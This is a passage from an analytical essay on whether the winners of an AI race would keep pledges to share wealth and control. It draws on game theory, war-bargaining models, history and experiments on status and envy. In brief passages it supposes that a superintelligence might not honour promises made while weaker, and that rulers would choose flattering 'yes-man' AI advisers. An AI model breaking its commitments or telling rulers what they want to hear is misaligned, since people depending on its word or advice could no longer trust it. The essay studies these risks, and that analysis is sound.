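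Honour is a more plausible motive. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people evolved it because a good reputation helps them over many dealings. Because much of that benefit comes far in the future, natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of lying and cheating than people who keep only the promises that help their reputation. That is why people sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same dislike. A human founder already has it, so half of their case against AIs doesn't apply to him.

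Honour, unlike kindness, is tied to the terms of the promise. The founder who would prefer to convert people can satisfy his kindness that way, but he would still know that he had promised them money. If the money is a trivial part of his fortune, even slight discomfort at breaking his word could be enough to make him pay. This is probably the best version of the abundance argument.

However, honour is unreliable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that cultures differ over whether people must keep deals with strangers, and that honour often fails when one side becomes much more powerful. They acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their treaties and many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. Laboratory experiments can measure how strongly ordinary people dislike breaking promises, but the people who win a race for power may differ from them.

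Honour also gives a motive only to the person who made the promise, who may not be the one who has to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI's sincere promise might not bind the superintelligence it becomes, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. A founder may change less than that, but a company or a state can replace everyone who made the promise, and their successors may regard it as someone else's promise.

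A promise could bind even a selfish agent if others could check in advance whether it would keep its word. MIRI researchers wrote simple programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages. A selfish program can get FairBot's cooperation only by being trustworthy, because it can't fake the proof. Voters, investors and employees can't read a founder's mind. They can look at how he has treated earlier promises and refuse to help him if he has broken them, but a founder who plans to break only his last promise would have a perfect record until then.

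### Would developers keep the cosmos for shareholders?

Another LessWrong dispute was about whether an AI company would choose to keep everything. One participant thought no company was evil enough to do that. Its AI would tell the staff that they could create a utopia and be rich beyond their dreams in it, along with everyone else. To keep everything, the board and all the engineers would have to refuse and give the universe to the shareholders. If even one of them told the public, the government would take over. The participant also couldn't see why a Californian would want tens of thousands of stars when two or three were available.

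The writer who started the discussion replied that revolutionaries also begin as idealists. He expected the company to keep maximising its profits, say for a few years that it would redistribute them when the time came, and then stop mentioning it. He added that owning more stars could mean living longer. Another participant pointed out that AI companies could already commit to giving all their profits to the public, and that if most hadn't done so when profits were already huge, it would be odd to expect them to do so when profits became far larger.

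The company seems much more likely to let its promise to share lapse than to have its board decide to break it. Nobody has to decide to break a promise that has no due date, because they can always put it off for another year. A motive strong enough to stop the company from refusing outright may still be too weak to make it share. A whistleblower is a better safeguard, but only while the government can still take over the company.

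### Small cruelties are cheap too

In the calculation above, a low cost makes even a slight wish enough to act on, and the wish doesn't have to be kind. The LessWrong writer cousin_it raised this objection to the idea that the powerful would spare 1% of their wealth and give everyone a moon. He argues that powerful people also have an urge to dominate others, and he expects a huge gap in power to produce more domination than charity. Some of the powerless, in his view, would live in pleasant zones that a kind owner paid for, and others would live under somebody worse.

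Even if most people are more kind than cruel, a ruler with enough wealth can act on both impulses. When money is short, spending more on hospitals leaves him less to spend on humiliating his enemies, but great wealth removes that limit. He could keep his promise to the letter and still make recipients praise him in return for their income. A guaranteed income would still be worth having on those terms, but it isn't what most people imagine when they hear about the moons.

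Cousin_it also worries about rulers who mean well. Such a ruler might believe that gay people need conversion therapy, and gay people would have no way to refuse it. Cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would prevent this, since rulers have always preferred yes-men and would choose an AI that agrees with them.

### Whether secure power makes people kinder

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd argues that rule by one human with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably turn out well. He says most people wish others more good than harm, and their behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Past rulers had to fear overthrow, needed their subjects' labour, and had advisers who told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with a loyal ASI would be safe, would need nothing from anyone, and could get an honest answer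 to any question. Herd expects a slightly kind person in that position to become kinder over decades or centuries.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10%. He stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers and that nobody should aim for such a future if there is a better option. He mainly claims that this future would be less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons.

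Herd supports his case with examples of harm that had practical causes. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese to get rubber, and a winner with machines to do the work would have no such reason. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd blames such disasters on bad information and bad incentives, and a superintelligence could remove both.

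His example of Russian serfdom supports his argument less well. Freeing their serfs would have impoverished the nobles, but Herd says they could have lightened the serfs' taxes and forced labour while giving up relatively little of their own comfort. They mostly didn't, which he takes to mean that they put little weight on the serfs' welfare, though more than zero, and so would have been generous if it had required a small enough sacrifice. It could equally mean that people find reasons to tolerate suffering they could relieve with little sacrifice, so the example can't settle the question. Herd also says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

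A commenter called the essay wishful thinking, arguing that willingness to hurt people for a small gain is what makes someone evil, so it is no comfort that past rulers had something to gain. Herd answered that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average. But someone who would seriously harm others for a small gain must care very little about their welfare. If he no longer gains anything by harming them, he may leave them alone and still not spend anything on them.

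The change Herd describes would also come too slowly to secure most pledges. He accepts that the early years could be rough, and jokes that everyone might have to celebrate the ruler's weekly holiday for a decade or a millennium before the ruler grows out of it. But a guaranteed income is due every year, and people who need it in the first decade can't wait a century for the winner to become a better person.

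### When several winners could pay

If the fortune belongs to several people, such as a company's founders, only one of them has to be generous, but each may prefer to let the others pay. Economists call this free-riding. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values, though only a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Without an agreement, each owner chooses the simulations. If they all built happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and so be a thousand times better off by their own standards. But any one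 owner would do slightly better still by building simulations while the other 999,999 built happy civilisations.

The same thing can happen with the guaranteed income. Suppose that a single winner has the whole thousandfold economy, and that *w*, the weight it puts on humanity's satisfaction, is 1/100. It would choose to raise everyone's income to about $156,000, so it would readily keep a promise of $100,000. Now divide the same fortune equally among ten winners with the same *w*. Each has a tenth of the money, so each dollar matters ten times as much to its owner, and each takes account of what the others have already given. Together they would raise everyone's income only to about $16,000. If they could make a binding agreement to pay equal shares, all ten would want to raise it to $156,000.

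Forethought finds the same pattern more generally. When people get less satisfaction from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, many owners who can't coordinate spend less on shared causes than either a single owner or many owners who can. Which of those two spends more depends on exactly what the owners want.

Separate promises might help, because a founder who has promised his own tenth can't honourably use the other nine founders as an excuse. If honour is too weak, the founders could sign a contract, but Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would work among large numbers of people. If everybody must sign before anybody pays, a single refusal ruins the plan, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't sign. Someone who expected the contract might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the cause, so that nobody would ask them to pay. A contract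 would probably work better among ten founders than among a million galaxy owners. For large groups, Forethought prefers a government that can tax everyone, but then the promise would no longer be self-enforcing.

But free-riding matters only if winners adjust their giving to what others do. Forethought notes that people today seem to spend a fairly fixed fraction of their resources on shared causes, and rarely change it when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. Such people wouldn't give a larger share because helping had become cheap, but they also wouldn't give a smaller one because others were helping. If each of the ten founders gave 2% out of habit, together they would raise about three times the cost of the guaranteed income in the thousandfold economy.

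## Theory: why security and control are not cheap to share

In the calculations so far, a winner who gives away a tenth of its wealth loses only that tenth. This is about right for a founder who pays strangers an income, but it may be badly wrong for a state that helps a beaten rival recover, because the rival could use the help to demand more. Research on why states go to war explains how the giver can lose far more than it gave away.

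### When a concession makes the recipient stronger

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some division to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which one side would have a reason to break the agreement later and no authority stands above states to stop it, so the other side may choose to fight now. The same time inconsistency kept Ben from carrying Anna's boxes.

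In a numerical example of his model, states A and B divide something that yields 1 unit a year. Both value next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. B is stronger for now and would win a war 70% of the time. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to A. Both would do better if B took 65% every year, which is worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A.

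But A is growing, and from next year it would win a war 80% of the time. War would then be worth only 1 to B, so A could cut B's share to 10% a year and B would still accept it. The most A can credibly offer today is all of this year's unit and 10% of each later one. That is worth 1.9 to B, less than it expects from war now, so B attacks.

In this story, B fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger. B doesn't expect A to invade, and neither state is mistaken about the other. In a race to build advanced AI, the leader is in A's position. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues on these grounds that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence.

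The positions can reverse once the race is over. The winner is now the strong side, and a gift that helps the recipient grow puts the recipient in A's place. Fearon's historical example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The islands were worth little, but the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. They refused, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both had wanted to avoid.

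Such cases may be less common than they sound. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) discusses a later model of Fearon's in which one state gives up territory and each concession strengthens the other. The states never fight as long as small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly. War can break out if a single concession changes the odds abruptly, for instance by giving up a mountain pass. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a concession leads to war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, which he considers less plausible.

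Money probably behaves like ordinary land in this model, since a little more of it makes the recipient only a little stronger. The weights of a leading AI model may be more like the pass, because whoever copies them gets the whole capability at once. Even in the peaceful case, the giver may keep conceding, because no single concession is quite worth a war.

### What a small risk costs

In Forethought's example, the winner of the race has 10,000 units of resources and the loser has 1. Suppose sharing adds a 2% chance that the winner will one day fall to 1 unit. The 2% is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Under logarithmic utility, the fall would reduce the winner's utility by ln 10,000 = 9.21, so a 2% chance of it reduces expected utility by 0.18. Giving away 10% of its wealth reduces utility by only 0.105, so the winner would lose more from the small risk than from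 the gift.

| How the winner values wealth | Giving 10%, out of 10,000 units | 2% risk of falling from 10,000 units to 1 | Giving 10%, out of a billion units | 2% risk of falling from a billion units to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (U = W) | 1,000 | 200 | 100 million | 20 million |
| Logarithmic (U = ln W) | 0.105 | 0.18 | 0.105 | 0.41 |
| With a ceiling (U = −1/W) | 0.000011 | 0.02 | 0.0000000001 | 0.02 |

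On the logarithmic assumption, growing richer makes the problem worse. The winner loses as much by making the gift as before, but it has more to lose if things go wrong, so the loss from the risk rises from 0.18 to 0.41. With a ceiling, a winner that already has everything it wants loses almost nothing by making the gift, but the loss from the risk stays at about 0.02 because the winner could still lose almost everything.

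The pattern reverses in the linear row, where a winner who values each additional star equally would mind the gift five times as much as the risk. So the winners who find it easiest to give money away should also worry most about their safety, at least relative to how much they mind the gift.

When a pledge costs little, a small risk can matter more to the winner than the expense. Suppose the economy were a thousand times larger than today's and the winner received all of its output. Paying everyone $100,000 a year would lower the logarithm of the winner's income by about 0.0064. A one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to a thousandth of that income would lower the expected logarithm by 0.0069, which is slightly more. A nervous adviser who exaggerated the danger only a little could therefore persuade the winner that the promise was too dangerous to keep.

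A single gift may also create a lasting rival, and the winner would then face a risk of disaster every year. At 2% a year, the cumulative chance of disaster passes one half within 35 years.

The same arithmetic can favour sharing. Suppose people left with nothing would turn to sabotage, and paying them lowered the chance of ruin by two percentage points. A logarithmic winner with 10,000 units would then gain 0.18 in utility from the lower risk and lose 0.105 from the payment. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Great powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. But this motive depends on the neighbours' ability to do harm. A winner with a decisive advantage has little to fear from people it refuses, and sharing with them may make them more dangerous.

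### Whether strong defences make sharing safe

Drexler agrees in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance alone doesn't make anyone secure. It changes what people want to fight over, he says, but escaping mutual fear takes working defences and a way to check that nobody is preparing to strike. His reply to the arithmetic above is that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous only if the neighbour can use it against you. If defences were good enough, the 2% would shrink towards zero and the winner could safely be generous.

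Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, points out that defence needn't be easier than attack, weapon for weapon, to keep states safe. States could agree to build vast numbers of defensive systems and few offensive ones, and rely on the difference in numbers. He expects AI to make this possible by letting states design and build complicated systems quickly and on a very large scale.

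In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives rough payoffs for choosing defence or domination. If two powers both choose defence, each gets 95. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each could gain 100 or lose 100. On these figures, a power would have to be more than 97.5% sure of winning to prefer a fight for dominance to mutual defence, so the case for restraint is strong while the outcome is in doubt.

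But a power that knows the other will stick to defence can still gain 5 by cheating. Drexler relies on verification to prevent this, and his proposal makes several other demands:

- Inspectors can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a condition he takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis.
- States can check one another's forces without exposing the secrets that keep them safe.
- The defences are in place before anyone is strong enough to strike.
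- The AI systems that design and run them do what their owners intend.

None of these is absurd, and the last two could come true for a time even if the others don't. Drexler supports the feasibility of the whole scheme with what he calls a truism, that advanced AI in the right position "can thwart anything". This claim is hard to assess without specifying a defence and an attack, and an attacker would have advanced AI too.

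Drexler is also writing mainly about powers that don't yet know who will win. He warns that if one of them became confident of winning, an adversary might see a reason to strike first. After one side has won, strong defences around the winner make it safe to hand out money, but leave everyone else exposed to the winner. Giving everyone else strong defences would protect them too, but the winner could then no longer impose its will on them, so it would have given up its decisive advantage. It might also worry that a well-protected recipient would be more willing to attack. As Forethought notes, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

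Defences don't address another motive, the value some people place on having power over others, which Drexler concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* "remains problematic". A winner with this motive would dislike Drexler's plan because it works.

### Control does not grow with the economy

An economy can produce a thousand times more food, houses or spacecraft, but it can't produce more control over a given decision. The shares of control over any one decision add up to 100%, so one person can gain some only if another gives some up. If two people disagree about whether to release a new AI system, one of them gets their way or they compromise, however rich they both become.

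Control also doesn't fall in proportion to the votes given away. Suppose the board that directs the leading AI decides by simple majority, and a founder holds all 100 votes. He can give away 49 and still win every decision. If he gives away two more, he has 49 left, and two other people might hold 26 and 25. Any two of the three can then outvote the third, so he has no more power than the person with 25 votes. He would lose just as much control by giving up those last two votes however rich he was.

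A decisive advantage is also all-or-nothing. Suppose the winner grants the United Nations a veto over how it uses its AI. If the winner can override the veto, the UN has only a right to be consulted. If the winner can't override it, the winner no longer has a decisive advantage on any question the veto covers. The winner can promise to share 0.1% of its money, but it is hard to define an equally small share of a veto.

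The best objection to this argument is that control can be divided by place or by subject. A winner who wants to settle distant stars may not care how Portugal runs its schools, and could let the Portuguese decide without giving up anything it wants. Many rulers have left most local matters alone. The winner could share this kind of control with little sacrifice, and it may affect most people's daily lives more than any other kind. Yet without a way to resist, Portugal would govern itself only until the winner took an interest in its schools. A Portugal that could resist would pose a small risk, and the winner would again have to weigh how much it could lose.

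Powell argues that conflicts are hard to settle because the sides can't bind themselves to keep an agreement, and he doubts that indivisible prizes are the cause. Even when the prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, such as taking turns or drawing lots. Similarly, a single AI winner could promise to hand over control after ten years, and nothing about control makes that impossible, but when the ten years were up the winner would hold all the means of refusing.

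### Gifts that the winner can take back

Companies and states can share AI while keeping firm control of it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about what the United States might offer other countries, lists many ways to do this. The government could offer a model one to three generations behind the best, filter its answers, slow it down, monitor its use, or provide it over a connection that an American operator can cut at any time. The essay deliberately focuses on benefits that the United States could probably share without losing its lead. It adds that these may not be enough to persuade China to stop its own AI development, since China might fear that America would later break the agreement, keep complete control of the technology and give China little in return for stopping.

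Even if the benefits never stop, the recipients have a complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still lives by his permission and has good reason to keep him happy. Someone who owns a moon in another person's galaxy is in much the same position, as is anyone whose whole income comes from a winner that can stop paying.

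Pettit argues that even a slave with a kind master needs protection that the master can't remove, such as laws that bind them both and a way to challenge how the master uses his power. So a winner can make people comfortable by spending a little, but can free them from dependence only by giving up the ability to take everything back.

Some critics of Pettit think he gives too much weight to the mere possibility of interference. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, they say, the slave loses almost nothing. On that view, a moon held at the discretion of a reliably generous winner is nearly as good as one owned outright.

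But "almost certain" has to stay true for as long as the recipients need the income, and the winner may change in that time. New people take office, and people already in office may come to want different things once they could gain overwhelming power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, calls this the type shift problem.

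### Why elites gave up the vote

Rich elites have sometimes given away real power. In the nineteenth century, they let poorer people vote even though they could expect those voters to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the elites did this because they feared revolution and because nobody would have believed a promise of money instead.

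Imagine a country of five people. Four are poor and earn 1 unit a year each, and one is rich and earns 16. The rich person sets the taxes. The highest workable tax is 40%, because above that people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach. If the state collected 40% from everyone and shared it equally, each poor person would have 2.2 units and the rich person 11.2.

In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally they get a chance. A revolution would destroy 68% of the economy, but the poor would seize the rest, giving them 1.6 units each per year. That is more than the 1 unit they get now, so the rich person must offer them something.

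Suppose such chances come only once in twenty years. The rich person could offer the full 2.2 units, but everyone knows the payments will stop as soon as the danger passes. If people value each year at 90% of the year before, the offer is worth only as much to the poor as a steady income of 1.17, so they would revolt. The rich person therefore gives them the vote. They can then set the tax every year and receive a steady 2.2, while the rich person keeps 11.2 instead of losing everything.

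If chances to revolt come in three years out of four, the promise of money is worth up to 1.93 a year. The poor can believe it because the rich person will nearly always have a reason to pay, and the vote is not extended to them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

The history they present fits their model fairly well. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. They accept that other causes contributed, including changes in the elite's values and competition between its factions, especially when women gained the vote. So fear of revolution was probably not the only reason people have shared power. The commitment problem remained important in their later work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024),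 in its background to that year's economics prize, uses it to explain why institutions that rulers chose in order to extract resources from their people often persist, even though they are bad for society as a whole.

An AI winner with machines for workers and soldiers might never face a threatening year. In the model, the rich person then pays nothing and keeps the vote forever. If everybody's income were multiplied by a thousand, the rich person would have 16,000 units and the poor 1,000 each, but the rich person would still have no reason to share.

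The rich person in the model is entirely selfish, but a real winner may be slightly kind. Slight kindness could be enough for the winner to provide a guaranteed income. It is much less likely to be enough for the winner to give people the vote, which in the model costs the rich person 30% of their income at any level of wealth. Giving people the vote is like pledging a share of income and letting the recipients choose the percentage.

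People in democracies already have the vote, and in the model nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson don't deny that coups happen, but they argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have votes and parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from people's ability to strike, protest and refuse orders. If automation removes that ability, a long-held right to vote may be easier to ignore than it was in 1900.

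### A pact that the weaker side can enforce

Sharing can also last because the recipient can retaliate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states towards "transformative AI", an advance that brings its discoverer a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to win.

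The leading state and the laggard can avoid the race with a pact. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The leader gets a clear path to victory, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Stafford and Trager liken this to the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

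Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, even though it seems simpler than sharing technology, because the leader keeps all its discoveries and its lead grows. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without consequence. The laggard would expect this and start racing again at nine. The leader would therefore stop paying at eight, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing stays credible.

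Payments can work if discoveries come slowly, because the laggard can expect many years of money before the gap matters. Under some conditions, payments work where sharing technology does not. A pact to share technology also depends on the starting gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the pact if the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to race if the laggard is three or more behind.

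In that example, losing the race leaves the laggard 4 units worse off per period. When Stafford and Trager lower that loss to 1, the leader breaks the pact whatever the size of the gap, because it no longer fears a race enough. The leader shares because it fears a race, so it would share less if it felt safer.

The pact also ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader keeps its final discovery, and neither state has any moves left. The laggard has received some useful technology before then, but the pact gives it no share of the prize. A promise to share the prize would fall due just when the laggard could no longer enforce it.

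### Safety for the leader or leverage for the recipients

In these models, anyone designing a benefit-sharing pledge faces a dilemma. Technology that lets recipients catch up gives them a way to punish a broken promise, and so gives the leader a reason to keep it, but it also makes the leader afraid to share in the first place. The leader is much less afraid to share money, but recipients who have only money can do very little if the payments stop.

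If the leader deposited a large sum now and forfeited it for breaking its word, the deposit could secure a promise of about its own size, but not a percentage of the winnings. Patell and Guest point out that sums which seem enormous today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. Abundance makes a fixed penalty cheap, just as it does a fixed pledge. Suppose the leader deposits 1 unit and goes on to own 10,000. Forfeiting the deposit would lower the logarithm of its wealth by 0.0001, while keeping a promise to share 10% would lower it by 0.105.

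*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small, reversible steps. For example, China might pause its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This is the same kind of leverage as in Stafford and Trager's pact, and it would end at the same point. The essay acknowledges that the usual ways of making promises credible may stop working when one country can break almost any commitment and lose little by it.

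Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about the period before that. They think it would be hard for the United States to reassure its rivals if everyone were certain that it would gain overwhelming power. In practice, rivals may doubt that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until they do. Modest assurances might then be enough to prevent a war. But assuring a rival that you won't destroy it concedes much less than sharing control with it.

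Recipients who want a say in how the winner uses its power would therefore do better to get it while the leader still needs their labour, their chips or their consent. The guaranteed income is easier to postpone because it threatens nobody. Even if its recipients pooled every dollar, they would have only 0.63% of the thousandfold economy's output to spend on fighting the winner. The winner could therefore pay them safely, but they could do little if it stopped.

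## Surveys and experiments on relative standing

In the thousandfold economy, a guaranteed income would be cheap for the winner and fairly safe, but the winner might still dislike paying it. Someone who enjoys being far richer than everyone else loses some of that enjoyment when everyone else gets richer, even if a third party pays.

The economist Fred Hirsch made this kind of motive central to his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wrote about positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. A degree, for example, helps a job applicant less when all the other applicants have one too. Even if economic growth lets everyone get a degree, it can't put every applicant ahead of the others.

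### Adding status to the winner's calculation

Suppose the winner's utility is ln(own) + *b* × ln(own/others), where "own" is the winner's wealth, "others" is the wealth of a typical other person, and *b* measures how much the winner cares about the ratio between them. If everyone else becomes a thousand times richer, the winner's utility falls by *b* × ln 1000, or about 6.9*b*. This loss doesn't depend on the winner's own wealth, so it is the same for a millionaire as for the owner of a galaxy.

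The guaranteed income would multiply its recipients' income by about 100, so the winner would lose 4.6*b* in status by paying it. Even if *b* is only 1/100, that loss is 0.046, about seven times what the winner loses by giving up the money.

| What the winner cares about | Loss from paying, thousandfold economy | Loss from paying, millionfold economy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own income (logarithmic) | 0.0064 | 0.0000063 |
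| The ratio of its income to other people's | 4.6*b* | 4.6*b* |
| Being first | 0 | 0 |

In this formula, caring about the ratio directly offsets kindness. A winner that puts a weight *w* on other people's satisfaction and a weight *b* on being richer than they are has a net concern for them of *w* − *b*. If *b* is larger than *w*, the winner refuses to share at any level of wealth. Slight kindness was enough to keep the promise when money was the only cost, but now it must also outweigh any desire to be richer than others.

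The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the kind of vanity. A winner that only wants to be first loses nothing by paying, because it remains first. So we need to know whether people who care about their standing care about the ratio or only about the order.

### Less money, but more than other people

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two hypothetical worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would earn half as much but be ahead of others.

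People cared more about relative standing for some goods than for others. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *Mea Culpa*, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, and holiday time was the least. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. This is mildly encouraging for a promise to share medicine, since few people seem to want good health mainly to be healthier than their neighbours.

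Access to powerful AI may be more like intelligence. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that one would expect people to be happier if everyone's IQ rose, "but it seems we'd prefer to be smarter than others." Solnick saw the same preference in school funding, where people don't want to pay to educate children who will compete with their own.

The Harvard respondents were hardly typical, but a much larger survey later found a weaker form of the same tendency. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions. Respondents could choose to have €3,000 a month while others got €2,000, to have €4,000 while others got €6,000, or to state no preference, and 32.8% chose the smaller income. The share choosing the relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose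 the relative advantage than the absolute one.

Behringer and colleagues also tested whether these answers came from comparing oneself with others. People who said they often made such comparisons were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, although the link for leisure disappeared after some further adjustments. People who were satisfied with their income were also somewhat more likely to choose the smaller income with the higher standing, but this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. If it is real, it counts against the abundance argument, because people who have enough may care more about being ahead.

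Under the formula above, someone would pick the smaller income in the Harvard question if *b* was more than 0.5, and in the German question if it was more than about 0.35. With a *b* of 0.35, the loss of status from paying the guaranteed income would be about 250 times the loss from parting with the money. To pay it, the winner would have to care about humanity's satisfaction more than a third as much as its own, when one seven-hundredth was enough before.

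But this translation assumes that people care about the ratio, and their answers are just as consistent with caring about rank. In both questions, the smaller income puts you above other people and the larger one puts you below them. Someone who minds only being below average would choose the smaller income and, as an AI winner, would pay the guaranteed income without regret.

A question that better fits the AI winner's case would keep the respondent ahead of others in both worlds, such as a choice between €4,000 a month while others get €400 and €5,000 a month while others get €4,000. Under the formula, anyone with a *b* above about 0.11 would prefer the first world, giving up €1,000 a month to keep everyone else poor. Many of the people who chose the smaller income in the real surveys would surely refuse to do that.

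### Rank or ratio

Studies of life satisfaction give some support to the view that rank is what matters. *Last-Place Aversion* (Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues, 2013) cites British research by Boyce, Brown and Moore, who found that people's percentile in the income distribution predicted their satisfaction better than either their income or its ratio to the average. Clark, Westergård-Nielsen and Kristensen found that, in small Danish neighbourhoods, income rank predicted people's satisfaction with their finances better than income itself.

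Kuziemko and colleagues tested whether rank matters more at some points in the distribution than at others. In one experiment, a computer randomly gave each of six players between $1.75 and $3.00 and showed everyone the ranking. Each player could take a guaranteed 13 cents or a gamble with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing $1. The two options were worth almost the same on average, but only the gamble offered much chance of moving up. Players in last place gambled about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. Those in first and second place showed no sign of competing for the top.

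In another experiment, players held $1, $2 and so on up to $6. Each had to give an extra $2, which they couldn't keep, to the player directly above or below them. For players in the middle of the ranking, giving it to the player below meant being overtaken. Players in the top half still gave it to the player below more than 80% of the time, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time, apparently because they dreaded falling to the bottom.

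If that is right, the strongest objections to a guaranteed income might come from people who earn just above it. Kuziemko and colleagues found something similar with the minimum wage. More than 80% of low-wage workers wanted to raise it, but support was lower among those earning up to a dollar above the minimum, who would have been at the bottom after a rise.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the laboratory result. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them. FORRT's online record of replications, in its *Last-Place Aversion* entry, lists this experiment among the failures. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to find the effect with the original design. But when they kept players at the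 same rank from round to round, they found a special dislike of last place and a more general dislike of being overtaken among players at most ranks.

A dislike of being overtaken would threaten only some promises. Nobody who receives $100,000 a year will overtake the owner of the thousandfold economy. In Forethought's example of two rival powers, the winner would stay ahead after giving up 49%, but not after an even split. A winner that cared only about rank might therefore give up 49% readily but bargain hard over one more percentage point.

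People may also compare themselves mainly with those close to them. In *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli asked people online to choose between income distributions for groups of seven or more. Participants tended to favour the poorest person, but the study also found some evidence that they wanted the person immediately above them to have less.

A founder would then worry about other founders more than about the people receiving his money. If he alone gave away a tenth of his wealth, he would fall behind them by 10% and lose an extra 0.105*b* in status. If they all gave a tenth, their relative positions wouldn't change and he would avoid that extra loss. A promise that binds all the likely winners equally may therefore be easier to keep than one founder's private pledge, at least if several founders end up rich.

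### Paying to make others poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested envy with real money instead of hypothetical questions, by letting people pay to reduce what others had. The experiment put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four at Warwick University. Players first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew it. Before the final stage, these favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

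Each player could then anonymously destroy other players' money. Nobody could gain by it, and destroying £1 cost a player between 2p and 25p, depending on the session. Even so, 62.5% of the players destroyed something, and the average player had nearly half of their earnings destroyed. Players were about as likely to destroy money at high prices as at low ones, though they destroyed less at the highest price.

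Most of them attacked the rich. Players without the surname bonus especially targeted money that others had received as a gift, and seemed to mind betting winnings less. An AI winner would be an obvious target for such resentment, particularly if people thought it had won by luck, but it could ignore the resentment if it had a decisive advantage.

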